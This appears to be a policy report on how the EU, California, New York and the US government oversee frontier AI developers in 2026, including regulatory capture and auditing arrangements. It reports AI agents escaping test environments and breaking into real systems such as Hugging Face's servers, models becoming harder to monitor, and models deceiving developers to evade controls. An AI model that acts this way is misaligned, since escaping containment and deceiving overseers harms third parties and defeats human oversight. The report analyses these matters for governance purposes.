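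3. **Demand changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** It can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access, or giving incorrect or misleading information.

The Office can move to the second step, examining the model itself, only if the documents are not enough to check compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. This reverses the American and British approach, in which governments test the model first and learn about the rest of the company's work only if the company volunteers it. Starting with documents costs less and suits an authority with few testers, but officials may spend months on paperwork before they examine a model.

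The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation would be small for a company of that size.

Refusing to provide information is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In practice, Euractiv explains, if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer. EU competition law similarly distinguishes between a simple request and a binding decision.

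### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

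Reports differ on how many companies were asked about safety. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, but only some developers of the "most advanced" models were asked about safety. Virkkunen did not name those developers or say how many there were, but she said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

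The two accounts are compatible if the spokesman was counting all the requests together. In that case, fewer than 30 companies had to explain their safety practices, and the exact number is still unknown.

The safety questions covered several subjects that a test of the finished model could not settle. The Commission asked how companies protect their models, electronically and physically, from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel, the Commission's group of independent experts, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

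These are sensible questions for an office with limited staff, because a poor answer would be easy to recognise. For example, a company either checks its containment before a hacking test or it does not. But the Commission has published neither the replies nor a summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answers were informative or just the tidy paperwork that some experts feared.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

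The break-ins by AI agents over the summer gave the Commission a specific matter to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX had reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

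On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that speeds up its own development, according to the Commission's page *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their safety and security practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might go unreported. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for evaluating a model under Article 92. Reports of the October meeting mention warnings but no formal alert.

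The Commission has since asked for more detail on how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the two companies changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices afterwards, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Asking for the number of incidents is especially useful because the public knows only about the cases that companies chose to announce or that a victim noticed. A false answer to the Commission could lead to a fine, so the companies have a reason to count carefully.

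Both companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of them, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, about 15 weeks had passed since the first letters and nearly five months since the Hugging Face break-in.

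### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

A formal investigation may depend on whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, a question nobody has yet put to a court. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved in the one at Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

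According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law was not written with rogue agents escaping during tests in mind, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to call an escaped agent a system in service. The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of business, and a model that breaks into someone's servers has not been supplied in that sense.

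The Commission accepts that it cannot police testing itself. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why lawmakers might want such a rule, but not that they wrote one. The last sentence of the exemption offers better support, because under it the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits a planned trial better than an accident.

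The Commission may find it easier to defend a fine for how a company manages risk than one for what the research model itself did. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models that are subject to the Act's strictest duties, and under the Code of Practice, developers should assess those models' risks during development as well as after release. If a company uses the same teams, test environments and monitors for its research models and the models it sells, the weaknesses that the break-ins exposed are relevant to both.

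Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation gives it authority only after a model has escaped. An official who wanted to check a test environment beforehand would still have no right to ask about an internal model without already knowing about it. Lawmakers could fix this by narrowing the research exemption for models above a computing threshold, but they would then have to protect ordinary research from the same burden.

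### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The year before, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. That request led to an expert working group, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

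Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, these companies have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

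The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. The company writes its own rules but must follow them. It can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played in them.

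Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

SB 53 requires companies to send confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that handles California's earthquakes and wildfires. The summaries are due quarterly, though a company can tell the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". A company that has carried out no new assessment may have little to send.

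Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- injury or death from tampering with a model's weights or stealing them
- injury or death from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

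The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no public estimate puts its damage near $1 billion. It might fall into the last category, which covers deception, but that category excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was designed to do that. So SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of 2026. The European code is much better suited to such cases because it counts cybersecurity breaches.

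SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities or a manager. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have not yet had to disclose anything under it.

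New York's act differs from California's law in a few useful ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The office can make rules and will publish annual reports. The act has no section on whistleblowers comparable to California's, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report legal violations or dangers to the public.

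New York's new office may matter more than its shorter deadline. In California, the agency that receives the reports cannot write detailed rules about frameworks, and only the attorney general can go to court. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the legislature instead. New York will have a single office that can ask questions, refine its requirements and build expertise about the companies.

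### What the first year of SB 53 showed

The most thorough study of California's SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law can reduce this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know while officials decide what else to require.

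The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for collecting evidence, but they do not show that SB 53 worked. Much of what the public knows about them came from the companies' own announcements and from victims.

Singer and colleagues mainly advise California on decisions it still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They want the state to strengthen the network of organisations that can check companies' claims and to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But they consider the law a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

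There are few specialists, as the careers of the people involved in the study illustrate. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law provides no systematic way to verify that a company follows its framework, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

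An early dispute partly supports this criticism. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that the company's published framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguard did not apply to that model. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its conduct. But outsiders could not see the internal evidence that would have helped settle the dispute, and SB 53 does not require the state to investigate such a complaint.

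Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that California leaves companies free to experiment by requiring timely disclosure instead of prescribing methods, and still gets the information it needs to respond to new risks. The argument depends on the state using that information, and the foundation acknowledges that the law's value will depend on how officials carry it out.

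From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying the companies. This will give the public a little more to judge by. If the summary is nearly empty after a year like 2026, that will suggest the definition of an incident is too narrow.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a disclosure law for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act were still proposals in early December 2026. Both will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

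Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. President Trump can still veto what they pass, and he has said he opposes robust regulation of AI.

A federal law could add to the state laws or, as OpenAI wants, replace them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single law would spare companies from reporting the same incident on different deadlines. But if Congress replaced the state laws with weaker requirements, regulators would lose information they have only just begun to receive.

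Meanwhile, federal officials can use older powers. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report listed by Bot Mutiny. These demands are compulsory and do not depend on an AI law or a computing threshold. But they normally follow a suspicion of harm to consumers, so they suit an investigation after an incident better than routine oversight.

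### Have the disclosures changed what a company does?

No authority is publicly known to have used material disclosed under these AI laws to make a developer change its conduct. The Commission is still reading the replies and has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a demand for changes under Article 93 or a fine. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known either.

Governments have affected developers' conduct in other ways. British and American tests, for which the companies voluntarily gave access, led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. The June order against Anthropic used export controls. OpenAI and Anthropic also conducted their own investigations after the summer's break-ins, then changed how they contain and monitor their tests.

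The one modest achievement of the compulsory powers has been to make OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions that their voluntary documents did not answer well enough. The laws may also have effects that are hard to observe. A company may fix a weakness before describing it to a regulator, or drop a plan that it would not want to justify in a Model Report. The Commission could also have obtained changes in private, since the Act lets it accept binding commitments from a company instead of ordering measures.

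It is too early to call the laws a failure, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, California's duties are less than a year old and New York's have not begun. But the delay is a problem when a developer can replace its best model within about ten weeks, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time the Commission decides what to do about July's break-in, the models and monitors involved may no longer be in use.

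In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to move faster and follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, starting with how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found.

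## What part can company staff play in regulatory work?

A regulator needs people who know how to build a frontier model in order to check what developers declare about themselves, and most of those people work for the developers. Officials can draw on their knowledge in several ways, but how far officials can trust it depends largely on who pays the experts and who makes the regulatory decisions.

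| Role | Who pays the person | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a regulator's questions | The company | The regulator |
| Helping to build tests | The company | The testing body |
| Secondment, a temporary posting to an agency | The company, the agency or both | The agency |
| Moving permanently into government | The government | The government |
| Certifying on the regulator's behalf | The company | The employee, within limits the regulator sets |
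| Working for an industry-funded body | The body, with the companies' money | The body, usually under a public regulator |
| Reporting wrongdoing | The company, unless it dismisses them | The regulator or a court |

### What each role brings

Company staff can tell a regulator things that may not be in any document, such as why the company dropped a test or which result worried the people who ran it. But their employer has an interest in the answers, and its lawyers may review them first, so staff have good reason to say no more than they must. At least this conflict is obvious, and officials can allow for it by asking several people the same question.

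A company's engineers know which settings get the best performance from its model, as OpenAI's staff did with ARC-AGI-3. But an engineer who helps build a safety test could steer it towards tasks that the company's model handles well, or let colleagues train the model on the questions. A testing body can reduce these risks by taking advice on settings but writing the tasks itself.

A secondment brings someone with current knowledge into the agency for months at a time, long enough to teach colleagues. Von Knebel describes British schemes that place private-sector specialists in government departments, and a Singaporean one that also sends officials to companies. Canada wants to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. But people on secondment expect to return to their employer, so they may avoid decisions it would resent. They also go back knowing how the regulator works and perhaps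 what competitors told it.

Someone who takes a permanent government job no longer depends on the company for a salary, but they may still own its shares and may later go back. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, recounts that Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at UK AISI and rejoined OpenAI in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected her work for the British government, but a regulator cannot assume that a new recruit has left the industry for good.

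An employee who certifies a product for the regulator knows the design in detail but works for a company that wants the product approved. Staff at an industry-funded body can compare several companies' models and could probably earn more than they would in government, but the body's income comes from the companies it judges.

Employees who report wrongdoing can supply information the company wants to hide, which none of the others will do. They may have a grudge or know only part of the story, so a regulator has to check what they say. They also risk their careers. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group gave few details, as one would expect if the agreements were keeping them from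 speaking.

### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

American aviation has gone furthest in letting company staff make decisions for a regulator. An airliner has too many parts for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to check them all, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any official. The FAA therefore lets some of those engineers confirm that parts of an aircraft meet its rules, so its own engineers can concentrate on whatever is new or risky.

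The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one. They stayed on the company's payroll but answered to the FAA for their certification work. Under a newer programme, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, and the company runs a unit of "authorized representatives" who act for the FAA. Good Morning America explains that Congress mandated the programme. Its critics said that delegation created a conflict of interest. At Boeing, a company vice president led the unit.

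The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots struggled to overcome it. Boeing had played down MCAS during development, and pilots did not know about it before the first crash.

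The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the longest public account of what went wrong. The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". They attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

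According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, failed to tell the FAA things that could have made the MAX safer. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA or its customers about the result. The committee called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued for a legal duty to disclose such findings.

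Delegating certification work to Boeing was only part of the problem. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Even if the FAA had taken back every certification task, its managers could still have given way to the company.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and other investigators judged delegation less harshly. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary recommended in January 2020 that the FAA keep the system. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The House committee considered that damning, because it meant an aircraft model could comply with the regulations and still crash twice in less than five months.

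Congress kept delegation but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids company supervisors from interfering with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit where these employees work, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The law improved matters, but the basic difficulty remains because Boeing still employs these people.

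A government that copied this system for AI would start from a weaker position. The FAA had detailed engineering standards that its representatives could apply, while AI developers still largely write their own safety frameworks. An agency too small to test every model may also be unable to tell when its certifiers are withholding information. If governments do delegate, they could at least apply the lesson of the simulator test by requiring employees to report any safety-relevant result directly to the regulator, whether or not a rule covers it.

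### Capture through money and through outlook

Economists and political scientists once used "capture" mainly for regulators who protected established companies from competition. The term now covers any pattern of favouring the industry over the public.

Money is the more familiar route. Officials may hope for a better-paid job at a company they oversee, and an agency may depend on the industry for its budget. Von Knebel gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which pays for much of its drug review with fees from drug companies. As its reliance on fees grew, it approved drugs faster, but companies also had to withdraw more drugs from sale for safety reasons. The fees may not have caused both changes. Patients also gain from faster approval, so even a clear link would not show that only the companies benefited.

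A shared outlook can influence officials even without any payment. They may come to see company staff as people like themselves, defer to them because they are eminent, or feel loyal to them after years of working together. This is a particular danger when the same officials deal with one company for a long time, as bank supervisors do. In AI, officials and company staff also come from a small professional world. Mikita Balesni, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, helped found Apollo Research, which tests developers' models, before he joined a developer.

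Close contact with company staff can also help a regulator. The employees who share the regulator's outlook are often safety staff, who may disagree with their own managers. An official who knows them well may hear about a problem before it appears in any report. A ban on close contact would protect officials from the company's influence, but it would also cut them off from the employees most likely to warn them.

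Capture is also a matter of degree. Von Knebel uses a distinction from the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, and weak capture, where regulation still does some good but much less than it could. A government short of specialists might reasonably accept some risk of weak capture in exchange for expertise. It should worry more about strong capture, in which a company can use an official approval to reassure the public about a dangerous model.

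### Do the safeguards work?

A cooling-off period stops officials from taking a job in the industry for some time after they leave office. Research on whether this is necessary is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. But other evidence shows that commissioners who later worked in the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. The second finding supports at least a rule that officials stop handling a company's cases once they start discussing a job with it.

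Cooling-off periods have greater drawbacks in AI than in most industries. Knowledge of a company's models goes out of date so quickly that an official who has to wait a year before joining a company may have much less to offer it by then. Some specialists would refuse a government job on those terms. A waiting period for people moving from a company into government would also waste much of the knowledge the government was hiring them for.

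Recusal is easier, since an official only has to stay out of decisions about a former employer. It works best when there are many companies to regulate. With only a handful of frontier developers, someone who used to work at OpenAI and still owns its shares also has an interest in decisions about Anthropic, because a strict ruling against a competitor could make those shares more valuable. Such an official would need to sell the shares as well as stay out of OpenAI's cases. Even then, a small agency may have only one or two people who understand a problem, and recusal may remove one of them.

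Separate funding means a regulator's money does not depend on the companies' goodwill. A fee that the law fixes in advance is safer than a contribution that a company can withdraw after a bad result, although companies can still lobby to change the law. Taxpayer funding avoids dependence on the companies but makes the regulator depend on politicians, who gave CAISI far less than its work required. Von Knebel argues that a shortage of money makes capture more likely wherever the money comes from, because an underfunded regulator has to rely on the companies for information and staff.

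The make-up of a board or committee can also bias its decisions. Only four of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists. The group removed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". Reserving a majority of seats for the public may only help for a time. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change until the board pays less attention to the public.

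None of these safeguards lets outsiders see how often regulators accept industry's arguments. Two Peruvian regulators, for telecoms and for energy, publish a table with each final decision that lists the comments they received and explains why they accepted or rejected them. This practice would suit public consultations on AI standards better than confidential test results. A regulator could still favour companies, but it would have to publish its reasons.

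### A private regulator that the companies pay for

In July 2026, three weeks after OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body to regulate AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicted that AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away. He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

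Under the plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. President Trump's June order sets the same period but covers fewer dangers. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to do so to release a model in the United States. If the body found a major risk, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

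Independent technical experts would sit on the board and review the models, and the industry would pay for staff and computing power. The body would write its test procedures with government agencies and the national laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. This division of labour would partly close the expertise gap. If six companies each contributed $20 million a year, the body would have twelve times CAISI's regular budget.

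The plan won praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk, who often disagree. Its appeal is that a standing body would be more predictable than the government's improvised interventions in June, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

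The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. According to people familiar with the proposal, it would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. That goes further than having an industry pay for its own oversight, because a company that helps write the standard can make sure its next model passes. Even a testing panel made up mostly of outsiders can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

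FINRA is also an imperfect template for an AI testing body. Nguyen and colleagues observe that none of FINRA's examinations has produced information that was a national security asset, whereas a body that tested every frontier model's hacking ability would often produce such information. Intelligence agencies might therefore want to control that information. Governments in Europe and Asia might also hesitate to accept verdicts from an American organisation funded by American companies.

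### Paying for the tools but not the rules

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggest keeping the companies' money and staff but restricting what either can influence. They compare a body that depends on developers' money to the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own products, and an agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the customer.

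Their design separates three jobs that Hassabis would give to one organisation:

1. **Deciding what counts as safe and as properly tested.** No money from an AI company may support this work.
2. **Building shared testing tools.** Companies pay for these and lend engineers to build them, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different testers' results are comparable.
3. **Testing the models.** Public-interest institutions do this, for example by pairing RAND, which has experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

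Under this proposal, companies would commit money for several years and, in the same agreement, grant access to their models, including internal ones. A company that disliked a result could not then quietly withdraw the money or the access. Evaluation would also become a profession with its own scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, instead of a step toward a job at a developer.

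This guards against capture better than adding public members to a board, because it limits what the industry can affect. But tools and rules are less separate than they seem. The ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the test. Engineers on loan from a developer could write testing software that favors their own company's models without changing the official standard. Testers would need the ability to inspect and change that software, and enough skill to see why they should.

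The design also needs someone to pay for the standards. Nguyen and colleagues ask for "neutral, non-industry money", which in practice probably means taxes or charitable foundations. Congress has been slow to fund CAISI, and foundations may have their own views about AI. The people who write the standards will need to understand frontier models, so some will have worked for the companies. Separate funding removes the conflict of interest created by a current salary, but not those created by friendships, shares or hopes of a future job.

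### The White House Accord

The arrangement that the White House announced on 29 September left much more to the companies. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, xAI. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

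1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

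The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on five with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
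| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Settle its minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Each company writes the standards that its auditor will check, and it will choose the auditor a month before it has to settle them. A good auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the draft, but a weak one could simply confirm that the company follows whatever it has written. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

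The accord also puts the auditor in much the same position as a credit-rating agency, since the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it. The reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send them to a regulator. The accord's internal teams work only for their employer, whereas Boeing's representatives, despite their conflict of interest, were supposed to be working for the FAA.

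President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start".

Even so, the commitments have some merit. The companies could start within weeks, without waiting for Congress. The first layer covers training and the danger of models breaking into real systems, which a test at release would miss. The audits will also create written records that an authority with legal powers, such as the European Commission, might later ask to see. The text allows for the commitments to become law. If Congress did that, it could change who chooses the auditor and who reads the report, which would matter more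 than adding a fifth layer.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Most of these arrangements depend on employees speaking frankly to outsiders. Two days after OpenAI signed the accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

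Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already written to OpenAI on 9 September, citing reports that the company may have limited the outside investigation.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI has not said publicly what the violations were, and did not link them to METR or Hugging Face.

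Each researcher gives a different account of the reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." In their joint letter, the three add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

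Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had senior people's support for the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

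Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel case. Wang's account does not involve outside evaluators, which fits OpenAI's claim of several separate violations. But one of the three was the main link between OpenAI and the organisation examining its worst known failure, and he says he lost his job because of that role. OpenAI has not published anything that would rule that out.

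The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. An OpenAI employee who gets a question from an evaluator now has to guess how much they can safely say. The researchers write that conduct which was normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next. An evaluator might notice only that employees had become slower to reply and more careful about what they wrote.

Existing law may not protect employees in such a case. California's law covers employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager, but METR is neither, and answering an evaluator's technical questions is not the same as reporting wrongdoing. Lawmakers could extend protection to good-faith answers given to an auditor the company has appointed, and could reasonably start with the accord's new auditors.

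The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help the company. It could keep some subjects off limits and, if it dismissed someone for discussing them, show which rule the person had broken.

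## What do outside inspectors learn when they work inside the companies?

Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal papers, sit in on its meetings and question its staff even when they don't suspect it of wrongdoing. Since October 2026, six people from METR have had some of this access at Anthropic. But bank supervisors work for the government and can order a bank to change what it does, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

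### Supervision as a model for AI

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. He uses "supervision" to mean a combination of two powers. Officials can get non-public information at any time, not only during an investigation, and they can choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or starting formal enforcement. They need both powers because without discretion they might see an accident coming and be unable to prevent it, and without a right to information they would have to act on whatever the company chose to tell them.

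Wills would start by prohibiting companies from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Companies would have to come forward, so officials could ask about an internal model without having to discover it first. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

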